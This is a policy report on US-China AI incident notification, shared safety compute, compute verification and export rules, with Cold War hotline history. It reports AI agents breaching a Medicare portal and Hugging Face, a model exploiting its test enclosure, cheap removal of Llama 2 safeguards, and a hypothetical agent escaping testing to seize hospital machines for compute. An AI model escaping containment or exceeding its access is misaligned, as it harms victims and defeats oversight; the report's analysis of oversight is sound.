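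### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the victim seems not to have noticed the intrusion. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

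At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, it waited between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Had they applied, New York's 72-hour limit and the European code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would both have run out. OpenAI might have met California's 15-day limit, but only if it found out in the last week of August.

OpenAI may have used the time to work out what the model had seen, since an early notice with wrong facts can cause needless alarm. But until a government knows of an intrusion, it can't fix the vulnerability, check its logs or look for other intruders who got in the same way. A first notice with three or four facts, followed by corrections, would have served Australia better than one complete account.

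Australia is an American ally and had good reason to accept that the intrusion was an accident. China would have less reason to believe a similar account that came ten weeks late. By then, its technicians might have traced the intrusion to an American company's servers.

### What the two governments agreed

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The presidents endorsed a channel that same week.

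The published texts are very short. ABC News described the Chinese statement as a single page, light on details. In the Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet has nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that it does not define an incident.

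Bessent's original American proposal was for notices about AI incidents that threaten national security, but neither published text of the agreement has that limit. The governments may have widened the scope on purpose, or they may have put off deciding which incidents to cover. Bessent has since described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover an OpenAI agent loose in a Chinese network, but it is less clear that it would cover criminals in a third country who attack an American hospital with a Chinese open model.

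Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". Washington therefore probably wants a channel that is voluntary for both sides.

**The threshold.** Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would both meet that test if they involved both countries, but so would many trivial incidents. Karson and Koh propose a much higher threshold. An event would have to endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude the Medicare case and perhaps the Hugging Face one. They would also exclude attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other's government, and handle those through other channels.

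A high threshold keeps the line free for emergencies, but officials who seldom use the line won't know how to. Karson and Koh try to solve this with regular exchanges of routine technical information, so that the staff on both ends know each other. Another solution would be two thresholds, a low one for a written note that can wait until morning and a high one for a call at night. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested something like the high threshold to VOA, saying that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident touching nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

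Karson and Koh, writing after the Beijing summit in May, propose that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and that the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration run the other. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. In practice, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who normally deal with trade and finance, have led the talks. CAISI would need more staff to answer calls at all hours. Lee and Hedlin put its yearly budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

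Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a larger body modelled on the regular talks between the two countries' navies and air forces about safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives would sit on some of its subgroups. A telephone line alone does not provide for review, and the Hugging Face case suggests review may matter most, since the useful explanation came weeks after the event.

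*Incident reporting*, a short policy proposal for the two countries, would require notice within 48 hours of an incident. It lists sensible contents for the notice, including the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact and the next steps. But OpenAI could not have met that deadline in either of the two cases, because it did not yet know what its agents had done. Starting the 48 hours at discovery would be fairer, though it would also reward a developer for not looking very hard. Karson and Koh report that arranging a call on the existing military telephone link also takes 48 hours' notice.

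**The companies' duty to report.** Karson and Koh agree with Triolo that domestic reporting rules would help, but they would start on a channel without waiting for the rules, because the risks are growing and a channel takes time to set up. They are probably right, since the line and its contacts cost little. But if the channel opens before the rules exist and a company doesn't tell Washington about an incident, Beijing may mistake Washington's silence for concealment. Each government should at least tell the other which events its companies have to report, so that the other can judge how much to infer from silence.

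VOA reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November 2026. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told journalists that they would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remark does not show that anyone had started to staff the channel.

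### An incident that crosses the border

Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes during testing through a rented server in a third country. It takes over machines at a hospital group in Chengdu to get more computing power, and the hospitals' appointment system stops working. The case is invented, but most of the delays below come from the laws and incidents described above.

*Detection.* The hospital's technicians notice the attack on day 0. Chinese rules require them to report something this serious within a few hours at most. By evening Beijing knows that someone has attacked the hospital from a foreign server, but it does not know that the attacker was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

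*The company's report.* If the developer is as slow as OpenAI was in July, it finds out around day 7. California's law requires a report only if patients were harmed, and the company normally has until day 22, 15 days after finding out, to file it. The state may pass the report to Washington but does not have to.

*The government's decision.* American officials have to judge whether the incident is serious enough, whether the company's account is right and how much of it to share. Lawyers will worry that an admission invites claims for damages. If all this takes two days, which would be quick, the case reaches day 24.

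*The notice.* Beijing needs to know when the incident began, which systems the agent reached, whether the developer has stopped it and whom to call. It also needs the addresses the agent used, so that Chinese technicians can look for it elsewhere. It doesn't immediately need to know how the agent got out of its test environment.

Once the hospital and the developer have both fixed the flaw, each files a short public account, and readers can compare the two.

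The Chinese government would wait more than three weeks for an explanation of the attack on the hospital. Faster reporting by the developer would help only if the developer knew what had happened, and on day 0 only the hospital knows. The channel would therefore be most useful if the victim's government could use it to ask questions. The US government could pass the hospital's evidence to the large American developers and ask them to check their records that day.

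| Step | Under present rules | With a question from Beijing on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer identifies its agent | day 7 | day 1 |
| Developer tells Washington | day 22 or later, if at all | day 1 |
| Washington notifies Beijing | day 24 | day 3 |
| Public entry | whenever the press finds out | about day 30, after repairs |

The right-hand column assumes that developers would answer within a day, though no federal rule requires them to. It also assumes that Beijing would give network evidence to the government it suspects, and Chinese security officials might refuse because the evidence would reveal what they can detect. Even a question that included only a time and the foreign server's address would give American developers something to search for.

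The same incident in reverse would be harder to resolve. If a Chinese open model entered an American hospital's network, the company that trained it might have no records. As Lee and Hedlin note, developers see much less of how people use a model once they have released it openly. The Chinese government could truthfully say it knew nothing, and American officials would have trouble believing it.

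### Public ledger, members' ledger or private channel

The channel would serve two governments for a few days, while a ledger would let others learn from the same events for years. The ledger's usefulness would depend on who is allowed to read it.

| | Public ledger | Members-only ledger | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | anyone | developers and regulators that accept its rules | the two governments |
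| Candour | good where a victim can confirm the facts, poor for failures inside a laboratory | better, if no member may punish another for a report | good on urgent facts, probably poor on blame |
| Danger from technical details | high unless entries leave out methods | as high as the least trustworthy member makes it | lower, though intelligence agencies will read every notice |
| What a rival can learn | whether a developer's record is improving, checked against other accounts | causes and repairs, in enough detail to copy | that a particular event was not an attack |

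Safety reports can be both candid and public. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes from pilots and air traffic controllers for the US aviation regulator. It removes names before adding reports to a public database, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. *Incident reporting* calls for similar reporting between the United States and China that is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

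The aviation scheme works because pilots trust NASA, which has no power to punish them and answers to the same government as the regulator. The United States and China share no such body. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because there are thousands of pilots but only a dozen or so leading AI developers. A reader could often guess which company had tested 1,200 agents at once.

Members-only sharing already exists on the American side. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services will share information about software weaknesses found by advanced models and will coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's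 *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Members can discuss an unrepaired weakness without publishing it where criminals could see it. But American agencies now publicly accuse six Chinese developers of copying American models, so no Chinese company is likely to be admitted soon.

Vulnerabilities are the most dangerous part of an incident report to share. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found vulnerabilities in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which also carries out hacking operations. American agencies keep some of the vulnerabilities they discover for their own use, after an internal review. An engineer in either country who shared details of an unrepaired vulnerability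 with a counterpart in the other could be helping the rival's hackers, even if the counterpart meant well.

A warning about a weakness can also look like an accusation. Xiao recalls in her essay that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She counts this among the reciprocal moves that could undermine the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials had told Anthropic privately first, the company could have fixed the flaw, or explained why it wasn't one, before the argument became public. A shared ledger would need to allow a fixed period for private correction before publication, and security researchers commonly allow 90 days.

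Public entries have a different advantage in that people outside the two governments can contradict them. According to Mint, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its enclosure during a hacking test. A Chinese reader may distrust an American company's claim about a Chinese model, but because the model is open, Chinese researchers can repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its closed models, so an American entry would need an outside investigator like METR to be equally convincing.

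The three designs can share one set of facts. Within hours of an incident, the private notice would give the time it happened, the systems affected and how far it had been contained. Engineers making repairs would get the technical cause. The public entry would follow after the repair and include both the developer's and the victim's accounts, but omit the method of attack. A developer would write the basic facts only once, and a false statement in the private notice would be risky if its author knew that a public version was due in three months.

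Some notices, such as those about military networks, would have to stay secret for longer. The two governments could still publish yearly counts of such notices sent, questions asked and answers received within a day, without revealing anything about the incidents. If the counts were all zero after a year like 2026, readers could conclude that the governments weren't using the channel.

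## Can computing power be reserved for safety research?

A developer can leave a failure out of its reports, and a rival reading them is unlikely to notice. If researchers from both countries ran safety experiments on the same computers, each side could see some of the other's work as it happened. "Safety-only compute" refers to several proposals of this kind, which differ in who owns the chips, where they are and what people may do with them.

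None of these proposals describes a facility that American and Chinese institutions already run together. The two governments don't seem to have announced one, though two universities could have a small, unpublicised arrangement. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of press reports on the Shenzhen summit, mentions a trade board and an incident-notification mechanism but no joint computing.

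The nearest working example involves shared software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that does not include China, ran a pilot exercise with testing tools built by its British and Singaporean members. Each institute can run such tools on its own machines, so the members don't have to agree on who guards the chips.

### Five proposals

In the simplest version, each developer would set aside a fixed share of its own computing power for safety research, with no need for a shared building. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its share. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI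 kept the pledge, because they didn't know how much computing power it had or how the company divided it. A developer can also meet such a quota by relabelling commercial work as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably is arguably safety research, but it also makes the product more useful to paying customers.

A fund would take the choice of projects away from the developers. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, reproduces a statement by scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 and called for a series of independent Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. Governments, companies and philanthropists would pay into the funds, which would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The money would go to safety research and to methods that let a government check a developer's test results without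 seeing its secrets. The funds could rent computing power wherever it was cheapest. The statement sets a funding target but does not specify who would supervise the computers.

A third proposal is a cluster of chips that several countries own and run together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares such a cluster with the International Space Station and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Some safety experiments use very large models, which need more chips than a university can afford. Sharing the cluster would save the partners money, and they might trust each other's results more if they trusted the machines. The cluster could be in a third country, though few of the likely hosts still look neutral to both sides.

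Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a much larger proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called OpenSeek. They think a race is dangerous because a country that is falling behind may attack before it loses for good. They also think disarmament would give up too much, because the same models that guide weapons could cure diseases. Sharing a model costs almost nothing, but a government could share an old model and keep a better one secret. They therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world, so that neither country gains by working separately.

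Both governments would put their AI investment into OpenSeek, which would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival can run.

OpenSeek, the proposed joint laboratory, would have to stay at the frontier to serve its purpose, so its computing power could not be reserved for safety research. Goldstein and Salib argue that a laboratory without a rival would be free to be careful. But each government would still have to trust that the other wasn't hiding a better laboratory at home, and the researchers would return home knowing everything needed to start one. The plan reduces the need for trust only as long as the joint laboratory is far ahead of anything either country could build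 alone.

The last proposal covers nearly all large clusters worldwide. Under the draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted purposes, such as running existing models, in data centres that inspectors monitor. Governments would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The treaty might also require, for example, that inspectors can reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

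Safety research would be only one of several permitted uses. But the plan fills a gap in the smaller ones. Even if a joint cluster in Singapore were well run, Beijing would not learn from it what OpenAI was doing on its own chips in Texas.

### What a thousand chips can do

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest rule to write and check. Its effect depends on how much computation that many chips can perform, which is quick to calculate.

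An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers usually use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ a year.

Belfield puts the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cluster's yearly output is about 60 percent of that. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The cluster would produce about 2.5 percent of that in a year.

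| Task | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 17 minutes |
| Reach MIRI's proposed limit for retraining an existing model | 10²³ | 3 days |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| Train GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
| Train Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The first row uses a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

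A limit of 1,000 H100s would therefore prevent anyone from training a frontier model on the cluster, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone from making an existing model more dangerous. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model using a single graphics chip and spending less than $200.

A smaller cluster wouldn't solve the problem, because safety researchers also need to run large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of at least 13 H100s and would probably take 16 in practice. A thousand chips could run about 60 copies, which is enough for serious testing. A cluster too small to retrain such a model would also be too small to study it.

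The limit would also weaken as training methods improve. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so at MIRI's rate of a threefold saving each year, a developer in 2026 could match it with about 1/81 of the computation, or one week on the cluster. GPT-4 is no longer dangerous by current standards, but the computation needed to match today's dangerous models will fall in the same way. The partners would have to lower the limit regularly, and each cut would make the cluster less useful for research.

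### How to enforce the restriction

Size alone can't keep the work safe, so the partners would also have to control what people do with the chips. The table refers to a model's weights, the learned parameters stored as files. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides approve each job | openly forbidden projects, such as training a new model from scratch | code that does more than its description; lessons that researchers take home |
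| Both sides can read the logs | chip time that nobody has accounted for | a harmful job with a harmless name |
| No connection to outside networks | an AI agent that tries to escape; files sent out over the internet | storage devices and ideas that people carry out |
| Joint custody of weights | one side copying a model without the other | copies that already exist elsewhere |
| A limit on size | training of a frontier model | retraining of an existing model |

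*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator logs what every chip has done and inspectors check the log. If the entries are true, the inspectors can add up the remaining chip-hours to see whether there were enough for a forbidden training run.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed limit for retraining, 10²³ operations, with 0.8 percent of its yearly output. To rule out one such run, the logs would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time. Real clusters lose more than 0.8 percent of their chip time to crashes, repairs and idle chips, so the inspectors would also have to confirm that chips the operator listed as idle were idle.

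Belfield recounts a proposal for detecting undeclared work on chips. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with undeclared work may answer late. The auditor then learns that the chip was busy, but learns nothing about the work itself.

Inspectors also need to know whether the operator has described the declared jobs truthfully. They could rerun parts of randomly chosen jobs to see whether the results match. But they would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or the model, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". A joint cluster might eventually become that data centre, but the partners would first have to establish trust in the cluster without a trusted data centre in which to rerun its jobs.

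*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer design that tries to do without trusted machines of this kind. Inspectors would watch the main connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their equipment would turn all passing traffic into timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change if the data change but don't reveal the data. If the inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs produced exactly that traffic.

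Other designs place the equipment inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip or server. Tapping individual chips would be very hard. Tapping servers is easier, but chips may encrypt what they send each other, and an operator might find a hidden route around the taps. These methods are still at the research stage, so a cluster that opened next year would depend mostly on ordinary logs and people watching one another.

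The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were able to only because they found a way onto the internet. A cluster with no outside connection would be a much safer place to test such agents. But researchers would still have to bring models and data in and take results out, so someone would have to check every transfer.

A less strict option is to limit the speed of the connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry a model's written answers but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would stop someone from secretly joining the cluster to a larger one. It would also slow theft, since a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy out over a one-megabit-per-second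 line. But 128 H100s could still reach MIRI's retraining limit on their own in a little over three weeks.

Researchers can bring an open model to the cluster without giving anything away, because both sides can already download its weights. Bringing a closed model could expose its weights to theft. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a capable government requires a higher level, and a joint cluster would admit people from two such governments.

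The partners could encrypt the weights and split the key, so that nobody could open the files unless both sides agreed. That would protect a model in storage, but it would protect a running model less well and would not prevent distillation. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to bring its best model. Researchers at the cluster would then mainly study open Chinese models, and Beijing might reasonably call that arrangement one-sided.

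Research computing programs such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot already review academics' proposals before giving them computing time. The pilot's reviewers mostly judge whether a project is worthwhile. Reviewers at a joint cluster would also have to judge whether it was dangerous, which is often unclear in safety research. For instance, researchers may have to train a model to deceive before they can test whether a monitoring system catches deceptive models. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also uses much the same code as training it to obey them, with different data.

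Technical checks don't remove this problem. The fingerprinting design can show that the operator ran the job it declared, but it leaves others to decide which jobs to allow. The two sides would have to agree on a list of permitted experiments in advance and argue about the rest. If either side could block any job, the cluster might be idle much of the time.

### Which joint work is least risky

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues offer some help in drawing up such a list. They put four questions to each kind of joint safety research.

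- Could it make the most advanced AI more powerful?
- Could it help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead?
- Could it reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid?
- Could a hostile participant use it to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They then applied the questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A danger they saw | What would reduce it |
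|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | proving how much computation a training run used | a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | developing the code in public and paying people to find flaws |
| Protocols | a common definition of an AI incident | a country shapes the standard to favour its own companies | limiting the work to what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | a joint cluster, or shared testing software | a partner turns the chips to harmful purposes | safeguards on use |
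| Evaluations | tests of whether a model can hack | methods that draw out a model's best performance also help to improve it | testing less sensitive matters, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas, verification research and protocols, less challenging than the last two. Verification research mostly confirms facts that a developer already knows about its own system, so it does little to help the developer build a better one. Protocols record what both sides know. The last two are harder because chips and general-purpose software are useful for almost anything, and tests of dangerous abilities can require secrets about weapons or cyber defences.

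These are expert judgments that nobody has yet tested against real cases of leaks or misuse. The paper also leaves out the benefits of each area, so it can't show which would be most worth the risk. Two of its authors, including Siddiqui, work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues and so has an interest in cooperation. But the paper rates a joint cluster, one of the field's more ambitious ideas, among the riskier options, which an uncritical supporter of cooperation would probably not have done.

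Bucknall and colleagues don't think governments should avoid the riskier areas altogether. They point out that one partner would struggle to make secret progress on a machine the other also uses. They also suggest testing verification methods on a joint cluster, which would combine the riskier infrastructure with one of the safer subjects. Another candidate is testing the systems that monitor and control AI models, which doesn't seem to them to carry the same risks as testing the models directly.

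On this reading, the first jobs on a joint cluster should be about measuring and supervising computation. Research on training safer models would come later, if at all, because it is harder to separate from research on training better ones, as with training on human feedback.

### The nuclear tests of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once ran a joint experiment of this narrower kind. They had agreed in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it.

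The two governments disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which record ground shaking from far away. American officials considered that too imprecise. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries shock waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger from a distance than an American test of the same force. For years this had led American analysts to overestimate the force of Soviet tests.

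The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electric cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. American officials said the result was accurate to within about 30 percent. Some American seismologists thought distant measurements were already good enough, and suspected the administration of insisting on CORRTEX to put off a complete test ban.

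In 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed to try both methods at both test sites. Dozens of technicians from each country lived and worked at the other's site for weeks. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The host also measured each explosion, and both countries recorded it on distant seismometers. They also exchanged data on earlier tests. The visitors needed to get close to the bomb without learning how it worked, so the host kept control of it, and the two sides agreed on measures to stop the visitors' cables from picking up signals that would reveal its design.

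The Joint Verification Experiment showed that foreign teams could take measurements at the most secret sites in either country. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström, two American seismologists, reported in 1989 that seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion agreed closely with the measurements at the site, so the experiment did not prove the American side right to doubt seismometers. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol that provided for on-site measurements of the larger tests, along with seismic stations and inspections. The treaty took effect that December.

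By then the treaty mattered much less, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States stopped in 1992, leaving inspectors few explosions to measure. The experiment had helped settle a technical dispute that had held up the treaty for years, but the treaty took effect only as the Cold War was ending. Better relations under Gorbachev made both the experiment and the ratification possible, so it is hard to say how much the experiment added.

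An AI version could be fairly small. The host would run an agreed training job on a few hundred chips and, at a time of its choosing, an undeclared second job. The visiting team would try to detect the second job with its own taps and logs, and then the two sides would swap roles. They would learn which methods work and how many secrets those methods expose. Neither side would have to reveal a valuable model, because a test model trained on public data would be enough.

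Two differences from 1988 make this harder. First, a training run can look like many other kinds of computing, whereas an explosion has one size that several instruments can measure independently. Second, the United States and China have agreed on no limit for AI training. The superpowers had signed a limit of 150 kilotons, so they knew what to measure and how precisely. American and Chinese experts could still test the methods, just as Western and Soviet scientists studied how to detect nuclear tests in 1958, before any ban existed, but their governments would have less reason to act on the results.

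### Washington's new rule on remote computing

Since November 2026, most joint clusters have needed an American licence. The Commerce Department had long required a licence for sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

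*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Two parts of the rule matter for a joint cluster.

The first applies worldwide. A data centre needs a licence for its advanced American chips if it gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Twelve million units equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed the threshold if it gave Chinese companies full access.

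The second part concerns Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. Advanced chips going to these countries now need a licence, regardless of who will use them, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

A cluster owned by the Singaporean government would therefore probably need permission both to import the chips and to let Chinese companies use them. If an American company owned the cluster, or if it were moved to Switzerland, only the second permission would be necessary. The partners could not avoid the rule by using two smaller sites, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres which share their work over a network count as one. They could not avoid it by using chips already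 in place either, because The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that installed chips can come under the rule when their use changes.

The bureau exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Its summary of the rule lists no exemption for safety research. It is also not entirely clear whether the rule covers universities, since the summary refers to "companies" based in China while the background section refers to any "entity".

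The rule does not ban joint work, because officials will review licence applications case by case. A proposal would be easier to defend than an ordinary rental contract if both sides approved jobs jointly and American officials could read the logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so supporters of joint research could ask for an exemption. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so if his department wanted a joint cluster, it could raise the idea both in discussions of the rule and in those talks.

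Chinese officials, whose companies have just lost rented chips, may be insulted by an offer of 1,000 shared ones for approved purposes only and under American supervision. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Moonshot AI had cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

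According to the same report, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though it is unclear how many the sellers delivered. Those chips included Nvidia's H200, which is at least as powerful as the H100. A joint cluster of 1,000 chips would be about 0.1% of that number, so its computing power is a weak reason for Washington to refuse a licence. A more serious concern is what Chinese engineers might learn from American colleagues, which a chip licence does little to control.

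Singapore's position is awkward too. Its government first said it was studying the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said that Singapore knows exactly how data centres on its territory use their advanced chips and can help American officials carry out checks (Head Topics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). A joint cluster would need that kind of tracking, but Chinese partners would want the same right to inspect as the Americans, and Singapore has not said whether it would grant it.

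A trial on the 1988 model would face fewer of these obstacles. A few hundred H100s would be enough to test verification methods and would stay below the worldwide threshold if the data centre served no other Chinese companies. If the two sides used only open models, neither would have to hand over weights. They might not need a licence for the hardware if they held the trial in Switzerland, or on chips in Singapore owned by an American company. American rules on sharing technical knowledge with foreigners could still apply to what the researchers told each other.

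## Do these measures hold when relations worsen?

Even a well-designed incident channel or verification trial is of little use if one government ends it as soon as its rival gives offense. Rivals need contact most during a quarrel, which is also when their leaders are most tempted to break it off. Since 1963 Washington has kept some links with Moscow working through invasions and war scares. Its links with Beijing have been much less reliable, and some of the Moscow links have now failed too.

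### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's letters. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It connected teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side an exact text and some time to think. Operators tested it every hour, according to the History.com article *In case of emergency the Washington Moscow hotline turns 50*, but for almost four years the leaders sent little over it except New Year greetings.

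That changed on 5 June 1967, the first morning of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and President Johnson answered at 8:57, according to Discover LBJ's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. Although the line had been tested hourly, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have it extended to the White House after learning that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, according to the website The Liberty Incident. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

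On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, close to a war in which the Soviet Union was arming Israel's opponents. He told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to pass this on. Kosygin replied that he had informed the Egyptian president. This exchange is very close to what supporters of an AI incident channel want.

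Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast. *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) concludes that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and works less well when ordinary diplomacy can't keep up with it. *Hotlines* (Miller, 2024) adds that leaders who think the other side is testing them may use a line to send harsh messages, and that a dishonest government can use it to spread false information. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to send Moscow what he called his toughest message. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, a claim Carter considered untrue.

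The line stayed open after that exchange. In *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon treat the hotline's users as a community so small that it would collapse if one member expelled the other. Each leader therefore has to put up with a lot of bad behaviour. But the hotline's survival doesn't prove that it prevented a war, and *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War*, another History.com article, says there is no evidence that it ever averted a nuclear disaster.

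### Navies and message centres

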